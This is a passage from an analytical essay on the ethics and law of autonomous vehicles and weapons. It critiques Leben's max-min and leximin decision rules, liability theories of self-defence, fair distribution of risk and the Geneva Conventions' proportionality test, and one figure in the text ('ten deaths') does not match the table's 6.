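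He also has an argument that does not depend on the veil. He thinks morality exists to make cooperation possible, and that max-min does this better than its rivals. In the prisoner's dilemma, as Philosophical Disquisitions describes it, two prisoners get two years each if both stay silent and five each if both talk. If only one talks, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Max-min selects silence for both, because the longest sentence is then two years rather than five or ten. Minimising the total time served also selects silence, because the two sentences then add up to four years rather than ten.

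The rules choose differently in what Leben calls "repugnant" versions of the game. Suppose a prisoner who talks alone also gets a reward worth 20 years of freedom to him. His gain now exceeds his partner's loss, so maximising the total favours betrayal, but max-min still selects silence. This is an advantage when people can benefit by working together, because few would join an arrangement that might sacrifice them for someone else's gain.

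But the passenger and the pedestrians have no joint project to protect, and neither do an attacking army and the civilians near its target. Someone will lose, whatever the machine does. Success in cooperation games is therefore weak evidence that max-min is right for emergencies or attacks. In those cases the argument rests mostly on the thick veil, which is largely a stipulation. It will appeal to people who already believe that a small group should not suffer great harm to benefit a larger group, but it gives anyone else little reason to agree.

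### Keeling's objections

In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, Keeling (2017) argues that Leben's use of the original position differs importantly from Rawls's. Rawls wanted to distribute primary goods. Survival is a primary good, but a probability of survival isn't obviously one, and Leben's choosers are picking between gambles.

Leben could reply that a car can never guarantee survival, so it can only distribute probabilities of survival, and everyone wants a higher one. That seems right, but if the choice is between gambles, the natural next step is to apply expected utility theory, which leads back to Harsanyi's position.

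Keeling also relies on a standard axiom of that theory, the Archimedean property. According to this axiom, when one outcome is best, one is worst and one lies between them, a rational person will risk the worst to get the best instead of the middle one, if the risk is small enough. Someone who crosses town to see friends instead of spending a dull evening at home accepts a tiny risk of dying on the way. A person who applied max-min to her own life would stay at home however small the risk was.

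Leben's discussion of flying makes the objection harder to answer. Of the three billion people who flew on commercial flights in 2013, 210 died, or about one in 14 million. He thinks people may reasonably accept that risk to travel. If so, it's hard to see why a person behind the veil of ignorance could not reasonably accept a small risk of being the worst-off.

One could reply that the axiom needs probabilities, which people behind the thick veil don't have, but that relies on the stipulation again. A better reply, which doesn't need the veil, is that we can accept a gamble for ourselves that would be wrong to impose on another person. A plane passenger takes a risk for her own benefit, while a pedestrian may bear one entirely for somebody else's. This is a good reason to give the worst-off person extra weight, but not to give that person's chances absolute priority over everyone else's,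 as max-min does.

Keeling also observes that leximin, given complete information, would save the greater number, unlike the tie rule Leben used in 2017. Leben's later switch to leximin settles the standard trolley problem but does not change the result in the car example, because 0.05 and 0.01 are not equal.

### A planner that combines several principles

A machine does not have to follow a single principle. Leben himself describes three ways to score a route on which a car might hit a cyclist. If the risk score is 10 for the passenger and 80 for the cyclist, adding the scores gives 90, taking the worse one gives 80, and counting only the passenger's gives 10. In 2016, a Mercedes-Benz manager seemed to endorse the last approach when he said a car should save the person inside if that was the only life it could be sure of saving.

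*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024), a thesis from the Technical University of Munich, presents a planner that combines several principles instead. Leben was one of the thesis's examiners. The planner generates many possible paths and estimates how likely a collision is on each one and how much harm it would do. It then takes account of four principles for distributing risk: reducing the total risk (which Geisslinger calls the Bayes principle), making risks more equal, protecting the worst-off (maximin), and considering who is responsible for the danger. It also has a maximum acceptable risk.

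Geisslinger's standard example is a car driving between a truck and a cyclist. Moving towards the truck increases the risk to the car's passenger, and moving away from it increases the risk to the cyclist. Nobody has to die in either case, so the car distributes risk rather than choosing a victim.

A simplified calculation with invented figures shows how such a combination can work. It uses only two of the four principles: reducing total harm and protecting the worst-off.

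| | Passenger's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive nearer the truck | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Drive nearer the cyclist | 1 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

With a weight of 60% on the total and 40% on the highest risk, driving nearer the truck scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, and driving nearer the cyclist scores 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.6. The car takes the option with the lower score, so it moves towards the cyclist. If the weights are reversed, the scores are 7 and 7.4, and the car moves towards the truck.

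This approach avoids the worst feature of max-min, since a large enough reduction in total risk can outweigh a small increase in the highest individual risk. But someone has to choose the weights. Geisslinger derived them from an experiment that asked people about their preferences, then tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The simulations can show how the weights affect different road users, but not whether they are morally right.

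Leben distrusts moral rules taken from public opinion, because people's judgements include their prejudices. He criticises an MIT online game, Moral Machine, for asking players to choose between victims described as criminals, executives or homeless people. Asking how to share risk among road users is much less open to this criticism, and most people who answer will be passengers, cyclists and pedestrians at different times. A weapon's designers could not easily run a comparable experiment. If they asked only their own citizens, they would leave out the civilians near the targets, who would bear most of the risk.

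Leben's own design for a navigation system also allows trade-offs. He imagines a landscape in which the destination is a valley, each possible collision is a hill, and the car rolls downhill. The height of each hill depends on the harm to the worst-off person. A deep enough valley can pull the car over a low hill, and Leben accepts that a strong goal may sometimes override a moral obligation. If military advantage replaced the destination, a valuable enough target could lead a weapon to attack despite the harm to the worst-off civilian.

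A maximum acceptable risk can prevent this if nothing is allowed to outweigh it. In the truck and cyclist example, a limit of 6 would rule out driving nearer the cyclist whatever the weights were. On a busy road, every available path may exceed the limit and the car must still do something, whereas a weapon usually has the option of not firing.

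## What does max-min say about killing an attacker?

Leben's payoff table includes everyone the robot's action would affect, including the person under attack. Near the end of *Ethics for Robots*, he applies leximin, the max-min rule with ties broken by the next-worst score, to robots that stop criminals and enemy soldiers. The results are humane when the robot can capture an attacker, but often indefensible when it can only kill him.

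### A robot that can restrain the attacker

Leben imagines police robots on every street corner and in every vehicle and room. They are bulletproof, carry nothing deadlier than a taser, and stay inactive until someone shouts for help. A robot then orders everyone to freeze, works out who is hurting whom, and restrains the attacker with as little damage as possible.

In his worked example, a criminal is beating a victim during a robbery. The scores show how much each person would lose.

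| | Victim | Attacker | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −70 | 0 | −70 |
| Restrain the attacker | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Kill the attacker | 0 | −99 | −99 |

Under max-min, the robot should restrain the attacker rather than kill him. He loses some freedom, but far less than the victim would have lost in health. His potential gain from the robbery makes no difference, because the rule depends only on how the worst-off person fares. If a warning would stop him, the robot should just warn him.

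Leben limits force to what would leave the criminal no worse off than the victim would otherwise have been. He defends this limit as a form of deterrence, which justifies force by the harm it prevents. The alternative is retribution, which gives wrongdoers the suffering they deserve. His example of retribution is Kant's claim that a society about to disband should first execute the last murderer in its prisons. In the chapter's closing summary, Leben writes that his theory favours "retribution", but this must be a slip, because in the same sentence he describes using only the force needed to deter or restrain.

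### When the robot can only kill

Under max-min, the robot should do nothing if it can't restrain the attacker, because −70 is better than −99. The beating may leave the victim disabled for life, but killing the attacker would be a greater harm.

The results change with the number of people and the severity of the attack. In each of these cases, the robot must either kill every attacker or do nothing, and each death scores −99.

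| | Losses if the robot does nothing | Losses if it kills | Leximin selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker would badly injure one victim | −70 | −99 | Do nothing |
| One attacker would kill one victim | −99 | −99 | Either, at random |
| Two attackers would kill one victim | −99 | −99, −99 | Do nothing |
| One attacker would kill two victims | −99, −99 | −99 | Kill |

When one attacker is about to kill one victim, the scores tie, so the robot in effect chooses at random which of them dies. If the attacker has an accomplice, leximin cancels one death on each side, which leaves a second death only on the attackers' side, so the robot lets the victim die. The rule protects the victims only if they outnumber the attackers.

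Uncertainty makes the results worse. Suppose a gunman is about to fire into a crowd of 200 people, each of whom has a 10% chance of dying. If the robot does nothing, 20 people will die on average, but nobody's chance of survival falls by more than 10 percentage points. Killing the gunman would lower his by 99. Under max-min, the robot would therefore let him fire, even if the crowd were ten times as large.

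The expected-deaths rule would stop this gunman. But if it counts attackers and victims equally, it is also indifferent between a murderer and his victim, and it lets two attackers kill one person. Both rules use only the size of each person's loss, and the table doesn't record who is responsible for the danger.

Leben could reply that the table leaves out future victims, because an attacker who survives may attack someone else and a robot that never kills may encourage other attackers. Including those victims would sometimes change the answer. But Leben's police robot responds only to immediate threats, and a woman's claim to protection from a murderer doesn't depend on whether he would kill again.

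### Enemy deaths in the total

Leben applies the same method to war. An enemy soldier might have fought for the other side if he had grown up there, so people in the original position would want to protect soldiers on both sides. A military robot should therefore capture an enemy unharmed if it can. A bulletproof robot has more ways of doing this than a human soldier, because it has no life to protect.

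Leben describes the rule that soldiers may not kill enemies they could capture as a widely accepted principle of modern warfare, but he cites no legal authority for it. The rule does follow from his table, where the enemy loses 10 points if captured and 99 if killed.

Leben accepts civilian deaths only if more people would otherwise have died. This condition is stricter than it sounds because leximin counts enemy deaths too, which he calls a "strange quirk" in an endnote. An attack must therefore prevent more deaths than it causes among civilians and enemies combined. He cites American figures for drone strikes during Barack Obama's presidency, which put the dead at 117 civilians and between 2,803 and 3,022 combatants. The human rights group Reprieve doubts these figures. If they are right, the strikes had to prevent more than 117 deaths if only civilians count, and more than 2,920 to 3,139,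 about 25 to 27 times as many, if combatants count too.

This is the case of the two attackers on a larger scale. If ten gunmen were about to murder a family of six, and a robot could stop them only by killing all ten, the robot would let the family die. Leben treats this quirk as a detail about how to count, but it prevents the robot from defending people whenever their attackers outnumber them.

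Leben suspects that fully autonomous military robots are too dangerous, and that machines working with people could provide many of the same benefits. He still wants those machines to use leximin to make recommendations and restrict attacks, so a soldier who followed their advice would also have to leave the family to die.

### Why a murderer and his victim are not on a par

The table leaves out liability. People are liable to a harm when, through their own conduct, they have lost the right not to suffer it. In *Liability, Proportionality, and the Number of Aggressors*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan treats liability as a matter of justly distributing harm that someone has to bear. If either a murderer or his victim must die, and only the murderer is responsible for this, justice requires that the murderer die. This holds even if he doesn't deserve to die and his death saves only one life.

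Justifications based on liability seem to compare each attacker with the victim separately. McMahan imagines a thousand murderers who come for the same person one after another. She will survive only if she kills them all, and he suspects most people would permit her to. Leximin would forbid it if there were two or more attackers.

But McMahan's intuition is different when the attackers are barely responsible for the danger, as when careful drivers lose control of their cars through bad luck. Many people think a pedestrian may kill one such driver to save herself, but killing a thousand seems wrong. McMahan proposes a further limit, which weighs the total harm on each side and takes account of how responsible each person is. David Rodin thinks each driver is liable, but that the amount of harm can override this. If either is right, leximin goes wrong by counting a murderer's death the same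 as a victim's, not by counting attackers at all. The number of attackers may still matter in war, where many soldiers are conscripts.

Liability also has an upper limit. If a woman can avoid a painful pinch only by killing the pincher, she has to put up with the pinch. McMahan calls this limit narrow proportionality. Wide proportionality concerns harm to people who aren't liable to it, such as five bystanders she would have to kill to save herself from a murderer. She may not kill them.

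Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes four main accounts, which give different answers in three standard cases. In the first, a careful driver loses control of her car and is about to hit a pedestrian. In the second, a homeowner aims a gun at an innocent man whom she reasonably mistakes for his murderous twin. In the third, the wind blows a man down a well, where he will crush someone at the bottom.

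| What makes a person liable | Driver | Homeowner | Falling man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being to blame for an unjust threat | No | No | No |
| Being about to violate someone's right, even without acting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Being morally responsible for an unjust threat, even if not to blame | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treating someone as though he lacked a right he has | No | Yes | No |

McMahan holds the third view. The philosopher Seth Lazar has objected that the pedestrian also chose to walk beside a road where a car might hit her, so the driver should not have to bear all the harm when the two of them could toss a coin. A coin toss is also leximin's rule for any tie between two deaths. That is reasonable when both people are merely unlucky, but not when one is trying to murder the other.

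A soldier who believes his government's lies about a war resembles the homeowner. Whether he is liable depends on which account is right, so a weapon's designers would have to choose one. Three of the accounts also depend on what he knows, intends or is responsible for, which heat and shape sensors cannot measure.

### Killing soldiers because of their status

The rival view, which the law has adopted, avoids these questions by permitting a soldier to kill any enemy combatant, whichever side is in the right. Liability to be killed depends on being a combatant, so it is the same for a volunteer, a conscript and a man defending his village. Revisionists such as McMahan reply that a soldier fighting justly in a just war has done nothing to lose his right to life. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, describe both views without endorsing either.

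Status is much easier for a machine to use, because a machine can see uniforms and military vehicles but not whether a war is just. However, status permits killing a cook asleep in a barracks, who isn't an active threat in Leben's sense because he is neither causing serious harm nor about to. It also gives no reason to capture him rather than kill him.

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists three common objections to the revisionist view. Many civilians might become liable because they contribute to an unjust war. Victims with no chance of success might lose the right to harm their attackers, because futile defence does no good. And people threatened with a lesser harm than death, such as political subjugation, might sometimes have no right to kill to prevent it.

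Under both views, the robot needs information about each person besides how much that person would lose, so Leben's table is not enough as it stands.

### Three ways to repair the rule

Leben's requirement that robots use force only against an active threat offers one possible fix. He suggests that a learning algorithm could estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, and that force would be justified if that likelihood exceeds some high threshold. A 2016 American test provides evidence that machines can recognise armed people. At a mock Middle Eastern village in Massachusetts, a drone picked out people acting as enemies and correctly ignored a crouching photographer who was pointing a camera at it.

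The active-threat condition protects the photographer, but it doesn't help the victim of a robbery, because it determines whom the robot may target and doesn't change the scores. Even after the robot establishes that the robber is an active threat, the victim stands to lose 70 points and the robber 99, so the robot does nothing.

The designer could instead leave attackers out of the table. The robot could then kill the robber, since only the victim's loss would count. But restraining and killing him would both score zero for the victim, so the robot would choose between them at random. If restraint left the victim even a 1% risk of death, perhaps because the robber might break free, the robot would always kill him.

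A more promising repair keeps attackers in the table but uses harm to them only to break ties. The robot first compares the actions by their harm to people who aren't liable. In the original example, restraint and killing tie at zero for the victim, so the robot restrains the robber because this harms him less. If restraint is impossible, it kills him to save the victim from losing 70 points.

Unfortunately, this version also permits killing to prevent a bruise. A bruise might lower the victim's score by only one point, but no loss to the attacker can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case, in which a woman could prevent a slap only by killing her attacker with a flamethrower. The duty to capture is also easily overridden, because the robot considers the attacker's interests only to break an exact tie. Arresting someone usually carries a small risk to somebody else,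 and any such risk would make the robot kill.

Another possibility is to discount the attacker's losses. If the robot halves them before applying max-min, the robber's death counts as a loss of 49.5 points and restraint as a loss of 5. The robot restrains him if possible and otherwise kills him, because 49.5 is less than 70, but it doesn't kill him to prevent an injury as minor as a bruise.

| | Restraint is safe | Only killing stops a beating | Only killing stops a bruise | Restraint leaves the victim a 1% risk of death |
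|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leben's rule, with the active-threat condition | Restrain | Do nothing | Do nothing | Restrain |
| Attackers left out | Restrain or kill, at random | Kill | Kill | Kill |
| Attackers ranked second | Restrain | Kill | Kill | Kill |
| Attackers' losses halved | Restrain | Kill | Do nothing | Restrain |

The discount gives the best answers in these four cases, but the robot would still let the gunman fire on a crowd, because he would be worse off dead, at −49.5, than anyone in the crowd, at −10. This failure comes from max-min itself, which never adds up the risks to different people. The size of the discount is also a moral judgement. It should presumably be larger for a murderer than for a deceived conscript, but the machine can't determine how much each of them knew.

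Max-min is more persuasive when it is used only to distribute harm among equally responsible attackers. In *Distributive Justice for Aggressors* (*Law and Philosophy*, 2020), the philosopher Patrick Tomlin examines cases in which a defender can choose whom to harm and how much. Suppose that a robot can stop four attackers either by injuring all of them, with 30 points of harm to each, or by killing one so that the others flee. Max-min selects the injuries, even though they add up to 120 points of harm and the death to only 99. That seems fair, because no attacker has done anything to deserve a much worse fate than the others. If one of them had organised the attack and forced the others to join, it would be much less clear that they should share the harm equally.

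### Is there a duty to capture?

McMahan holds that nobody is liable to unnecessary harm, so if a robot can safely capture an attacker, killing him violates a right he still has. On this view, the duty to capture is part of liability, and a designer doesn't have to add it as a separate rule.

Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, disagrees. He argues that culpable aggressors also forfeit certain rights against unnecessary force, while innocent aggressors forfeit only their right against necessary force. So someone who kills a murderer when a punch would have stopped him may not have wronged the murderer. But Steinhoff doesn't conclude that the killing is justified. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he defends the limit on unnecessary force as a precaution, because a defender can never be sure that the aggressor isn't innocent.

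This is an especially good reason for a machine to prefer capture. As the classifier example showed, even if software is right 95% of the time, half of the people it labels as fighters may be civilians. An army can release a civilian it has captured by mistake. The argument from precaution also applies to a target whose status would make killing him lawful, since the machine may be wrong about his status.

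The argument is weaker when capture would endanger someone else. A robot that chases a gunman through a market to handcuff him may cause more deaths than one that shoots him at once. The discounted version of max-min can partly account for this, since a high enough risk to a single bystander would outweigh the attacker's discounted loss. It would still ignore small risks to many shoppers.

Most existing weapons can't capture anyone. A missile can hit, miss or stay on its launcher, so its payoff table has no row for capture. Leben's argument for capture therefore gives little guidance on such weapons, except that an army should send something else when it can.

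### Would the rule prevent wars of aggression?

Leben claims that his method "necessarily" prevents military robots from being used in wars of aggression. This is partly true, since a robot that may act only against active threats wouldn't open fire on a peaceful town.

An invading army could easily get around this. Suppose its soldiers cross a border with their robots, and a villager raises a rifle to defend her home. A robot would treat her as an active threat because she is armed and about to shoot someone. If the robot does nothing, a soldier may die. If it disarms and handcuffs her, nobody loses more than 10 points, so it handcuffs her. By repeating this in every village, the robots could help conquer a country without breaking the rule.

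Leben might answer that the robots could also withdraw, which would harm nobody and therefore score better than handcuffing the villager. But a government that has ordered an invasion is unlikely to include withdrawal in the list of actions. Even if an international body forced every state to include it, the defenders' robots would have the option too. Suppose conquest would reduce each citizen's opportunity by 30 points, and resisting would kill at least one person. Max-min would then require the defenders to surrender unless they could capture the invaders without serious harm, so the rule would make a war of aggression easier to win, even though it would also make one harder to start.

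To tell the villager from the invader, the robot would need to determine whose threat is unjust. Leben says his definition of an enemy doesn't depend on any country's laws or policies, which at least stops a government from simply declaring the villager a criminal. But the definition refers only to causing harm or being about to, and both sides in a battle do that. Adding the word "unjust" would help in theory, but the robot's owner would decide which wars counted as just.

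Human soldiers can sometimes refuse to fight. McMahan (2011), in *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War*, argues that they ought to disobey an order to fight in a war that lacks a just cause. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that autonomous weapons would undermine the hope of preventing unjust wars through such refusals, because a government with enough of these weapons would need fewer people to agree to fight. The weapons might make a war of aggression easier to start, whatever rule they followed on the battlefield.

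### Sharing the risk fairly

Simpson and Müller ask whether an army that uses autonomous weapons distributes the risks of war fairly. They don't ask a machine to weigh an attacker's life against a victim's. Their argument responds to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who objects that nobody could be held responsible when such a weapon kills unjustly.

They compare a weapon to a bridge. No engineer can build a bridge that will survive every possible flood, so society decides how reliable it has to be. Simpson and Müller call this required reliability the tolerance level. If a bridge that meets the standard collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, it may be that nobody is to blame. They think the same could be true of a weapon that kills, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, provided that it meets two conditions:

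1. It exposes enemy civilians to less risk than an all-human army would.
2. It keeps that risk as low as is technologically feasible.

They explain what makes a distribution of risk fair by discussing ways to protect 20 million people from a danger that would otherwise kill 40 of them on average. They take policies E and F from the philosopher James Lenman and add G and H.

| | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths | Highest individual risk |
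|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 | 1 in 500,000 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 | 1 in 1 million |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 | 1 in 100,000 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 | 1 in 1 million |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 | 1 in 2 million |

Policy F results in fewer deaths than E, but Simpson and Müller object to it because it makes a million people five times as likely to die in order to protect the others. They compare autonomous weapons to G. These weapons remove the risk to the attacking army's soldiers and reduce the risk to enemy civilians. H would be fairer, but it isn't available, because the army can take its own soldiers off the battlefield but not the enemy's civilians.

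Leximin matches all of these judgements. It ranks H first and F last, and it ranks G above E because the two have the same highest risk but G eliminates the risk for half of the population. Simpson and Müller point out that Rawls's principle would favour an improvement for the worst-off even if it increased inequality. Leximin does better here than in the robbery because nobody in these examples is attacking anyone, so the table doesn't need a column for responsibility.

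But their approach doesn't solve the problem of the attacker. They assume for simplicity that combatants have no complaint about being killed, which amounts to leaving attackers out of the table. Their two conditions would therefore allow a weapon to kill soldiers it could have captured, as long as civilians were no less safe.

The first condition also needs to hold for each civilian, not just on average. Suppose that a human army would expose each of 1,000 civilians to a 1% risk of death, causing 10 expected deaths. Autonomous weapons reduce the risk to 0.5% for 900 of them but raise it to 3% for 100 who drive trucks that resemble military vehicles. The average risk falls, with 7.5 expected deaths, but the drivers are three times as likely to die. This is policy F again. Simpson and Müller's own principle, that a risk must be justifiable to each person who bears it, implies that the weapons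 should have to reduce the drivers' risk too.

Simpson and Müller reject the view that an army may increase the danger to enemy civilians to protect its own soldiers. A weapon would therefore fail their test if it put enemy civilians at greater risk than a human force would, even if it saved 100 of its owner's soldiers. This is a demanding standard, since protecting soldiers is one of the main reasons for building such weapons. Nobody has settled whether the weapons would put civilians at greater risk than human forces do. When Simpson and Müller were writing in 2015, the roboticist Ronald Arkin expected the weapons to reduce the risk to civilians, and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey expected the opposite.

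The comparison also takes the war for granted. If autonomous weapons halved the danger to civilians during a war but made wars three times as likely, the overall danger would rise by half. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that the weapons might make governments too willing to fight, and say their conditions are necessary but not sufficient.

Their comparison is least convincing when the army using the weapons is the aggressor. They liken the weapons to a dam that might collapse but still leaves the villagers below it safer than they were before it was built. The council that built the dam didn't cause the floods, but an invading government causes all of the danger, whether it sends soldiers or machines, and the civilians can reasonably object that it should have sent neither. The comparison is more persuasive for a country defending itself, because it has to fight with either soldiers or machines.

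## How does the law weigh civilian lives, and can that be computed?

The law of armed conflict requires an attacking army to weigh the harm to civilians, but not to enemy soldiers, against military advantage. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, prohibits an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, injuries or damage that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 repeats this proportionality test for people who plan or decide on attacks. The United States and Israel have not ratified the treaty, but both accept proportionality as customary law.

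### What the words mean

Because the harm has to be "expected", the test applies to the forecast, not the outcome. An attack may be lawful even if it kills 30 people in a shelter nobody could have known about, or unlawful even if, by luck, it kills nobody. Australia declared that commanders necessarily decide on the information available to them at the time, in a statement reproduced in the World Intellectual Property Organization's legal database.

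The word "expected" doesn't specify which summary of a forecast to use, such as the average or the most likely number of deaths. A programmer has to choose one, although lawyers can leave the question open. For an attack with a 1% chance of killing 100 civilians, the average is one death, but the most likely number is zero.

Whether expected civilian deaths are "excessive" depends on the military value of the target, and the treaty contains no number or ratio. One expected death may be excessive if the target is an empty truck, while several may not be if the target is the enemy's main headquarters.

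Lawyers usually take "concrete and direct" to mean that the military advantage must be substantial and fairly immediate, which rules out hopes such as lower enemy morale next year. The treaty has no matching limit on harm, which only has to be expected. This difference gives some support to lawyers who would count the deaths that follow when a water supply fails.

Australia also declared that military advantage means the advantage anticipated from the attack as a whole, including the security of the attacking forces. On this view, an army may accept more civilian deaths to keep its own soldiers safe. Simpson and Müller reject this view. The question was contentious enough that the ICRC gave it a separate session at a 2016 expert meeting on proportionality.

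A designer also needs to know whom to count. The proportionality test in Article 51(5)(b) mentions only civilians. Article 41 forbids attacking a soldier who is too badly wounded to defend himself, but lawyers dispute whether attackers must count him in the proportionality test. Civilians whom the enemy uses as shields do count, because Article 51(8) keeps the attacker's duties in force even when the other side breaks the law.

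### A ceiling, and a duty to stay as far below it as possible

Proportionality limits how much incidental harm an attack may cause. The separate duty of precautions requires attackers to take all feasible steps to avoid incidental harm and "in any event" to minimise it, so an attack can satisfy one duty and violate the other.

Suppose an army wants to destroy a fuel depot, and four or more expected civilian deaths would be excessive.

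| Way of attacking | Expected civilian deaths | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb at noon | 6 | No, the harm is excessive |
| Large bomb at night | 3 | Only if the missile is not feasible |
| Small missile at night | 1 | Yes |

If bombing the depot at noon were the army's only option, it would be the least harmful way to destroy it, but it would still be unlawful because ten deaths would be excessive. If the depot were important enough that ten deaths would not be excessive, the noon bombing would pass the proportionality test but would still be unlawful while either night attack was feasible.

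Article 57(3) extends the same idea to the choice of target. When an army could gain a similar advantage by attacking any of several military objectives, it must choose the one where it expects an attack to cause "the least danger to civilian lives and to civilian objects". If destroying either of two bridges would stop a convoy, the army must attack the one further from the houses.

The duty to minimise harm is harder to program than it looks because, like the ceiling, it involves military considerations as well as civilian harm. It requires only what is "feasible", which many states interpret as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including the military circumstances. An army with five small missiles left might want to keep them for a target that a bomb can't reach. Someone then has to compare the value of a missile with two civilian lives to decide whether the army may use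 the bomb on the depot.

A speaker at a roundtable held by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021) said the duty to take precautions continues after planning, usually until the attack and sometimes through it. The duty falls on people with the authority and practical ability to take those precautions. Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only at or above a particular level of command, but the speaker saw no basis for that in the treaty.

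Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the harm would be excessive, but it doesn't specify to whom this must be apparent. Once a person has launched an autonomous weapon and lost contact with it, nobody can realistically cancel the attack. Only the weapon's sensors might detect that a crowd has gathered. Unless somebody has programmed the weapon to respond, the duty to cancel, which was meant to last until impact, will in practice end at launch.

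### Eleven civilians and two attacks

A hypothetical case shows how the law differs from the two decision rules. A shopkeeper and ten factory workers, all civilians, are near a target. Attacks X and Y would bring the same military advantage.

| | Shopkeeper's survival | Each worker's survival | Expected deaths | Lowest survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Attack Y | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
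| Abstain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The expected-deaths rule selects attack X, because X has 0.5 expected deaths and Y has 1.0. Max-min selects Y, because every worker has a 90% chance of surviving Y, while the shopkeeper has only a 50% chance of surviving X.

Proportionality permits both X and Y if both are below the ceiling. If one expected death would be excessive but half an expected death would not, it permits only X. The duty of precautions requires a choice between them, and "incidental loss of civilian life" most naturally refers to the total, which favours X. Neither provision mentions how the risk is spread. Article 57(3) refers to "danger" rather than deaths, but this is weak support for max-min because the danger is to civilian lives in general.

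Even so, an officer could honestly believe that Y is the less harmful attack. Suppose the ten workers are in one building, which has a 10% chance of collapsing and killing them all. Attack Y still causes 1.0 expected deaths, but it will probably kill nobody, while X has a 50% chance of killing the shopkeeper. The law favours the expected-deaths rule only if "expected" means the average.

As in the radar example, both rules select not attacking once that is an option. A designer who wants them to permit any attack therefore has to include the people the attack would protect.

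Suppose the target is a rocket launcher, and each of 20 people in a nearby town has only an 80% chance of surviving if it is left alone. Abstaining now means four expected deaths and a lowest survival probability of 0.8. The expected-deaths rule selects X, and max-min selects Y because 0.9 is higher than 0.8. But if the launcher exposed 1,000 people to a 5% risk of death each, max-min would select abstaining, because the lowest survival probability would be 0.95, even though the rockets would kill 50 people on average.

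Adding the people an attack would protect to the table makes max-min usable, but the result is a moral test of whether to attack, not a version of the legal one. An army doesn't violate the proportionality rule by not attacking, however many people an attack would have protected. The rule also allows an attack that protects nobody, such as one to take a bridge during an advance, as long as the incidental harm isn't excessive compared with the military advantage. The same test applies to both sides, so an aggressor's military advantage counts too.

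### Why there is no exchange rate

To compute the legal ceiling, a machine would need something like this formula:

permitted civilian harm = coefficient × military advantage

The political scientist Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, who has studied how experts apply the test, uses the same idea. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, he says of the coefficient that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

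Civilian deaths can be counted, although the treaty also requires attackers to combine them with injuries and damaged buildings, but military advantage has no natural unit. A radar may be vital on the morning of an air raid and almost worthless the next day, and its value also depends on whether the enemy has a spare. If a staff officer rates the radar at 10 and a headquarters at 50, a coefficient of 0.2 deaths per point would permit two deaths for the radar and ten for the headquarters. Another officer could rate them at 1 and 5 and get the same limits with a coefficient of 2. The ratings can record how much more one target matters than the other, but they can't determine how many civilian deaths are permissible for either.

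Leben's method avoids the problem by measuring advantage in lives saved, so both sides of the comparison use the same unit. But the number of lives saved is hard to forecast, and the method gives no weight to an advantage that saves nobody.

Some comparisons are possible even without a unit. Killing 100 civilians to destroy one truck would clearly be excessive. People can also extend a judgement to other cases without measuring anything. If four expected deaths are acceptable for a certain headquarters, three must be acceptable for the same target or a more important one. If two are excessive for a truck, three are excessive for that truck or anything less important. A machine could apply this reasoning with only a ranking of targets by importance. But it couldn't determine whether three expected deaths are acceptable for a bridge that ranks between the truck and the headquarters, and the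 hard decisions are likely to be of this kind.

### Where a machine could get its weights

One proposal is to take the standard for excessive civilian harm from past decisions. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control published but did not endorse, observes that commanders have little objective basis for judging what civilian harm is excessive, apart from examples and court rulings. A programmer could put the same examples into a database. The machine would look for attacks consistent with them, and people would review its decisions afterwards, as they review a commander's.

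A program can learn from such a database what commanders have done, but not whether they were right. It would also need the attacks they refused, because approvals alone show only that the most civilian deaths commanders would accept is at least as high as the number they approved. It also matters whether the program is trained on expected or actual deaths. Suppose commanders approve an attack expecting five civilian deaths, and it kills 15. A program trained on outcomes would wrongly infer that the commanders had accepted 15 deaths, and would apply that standard to later attacks.

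A fixed casualty limit, like the non-combatant casualty values that American commanders once used, is much easier to compute, but it is the same for every target. A limit of three permits three deaths whether the target is a truck or a headquarters. Separate limits for different kinds of target would be closer to the law, but they still would not adjust to changes in circumstances.

Limits also protect civilians less when an army splits an attack into smaller ones. If 20 drones attack a depot and each is expected to kill 0.4 civilians, every drone is below a limit of one death, but the expected total is eight. An army that follows Australia in counting the advantage from the attack as a whole must also count the harm from the whole attack.

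The most promising approach is for a commander to set limits on expected civilian deaths for each mission. Before activating the weapon, she might permit up to two expected deaths for attacking a radar and none for attacking a truck. This leaves the moral judgement to her, and the machine only has to compare its forecast with her limit.

Her number can become outdated. Suppose five radars guard an air corridor and destroying any two of them opens it. Two expected deaths may be acceptable for each of the first two radars. But if the weapon still permits two deaths for each of the other three, it could cause six more for almost no advantage, because the corridor is already open. The commander can reduce the problem by limiting the number of targets and setting her values to expire after an hour. How long such an assessment remains valid is an open legal question, according to a 2021 study,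 cited by Sari, from a Stockholm research institute.

### How far experts agree

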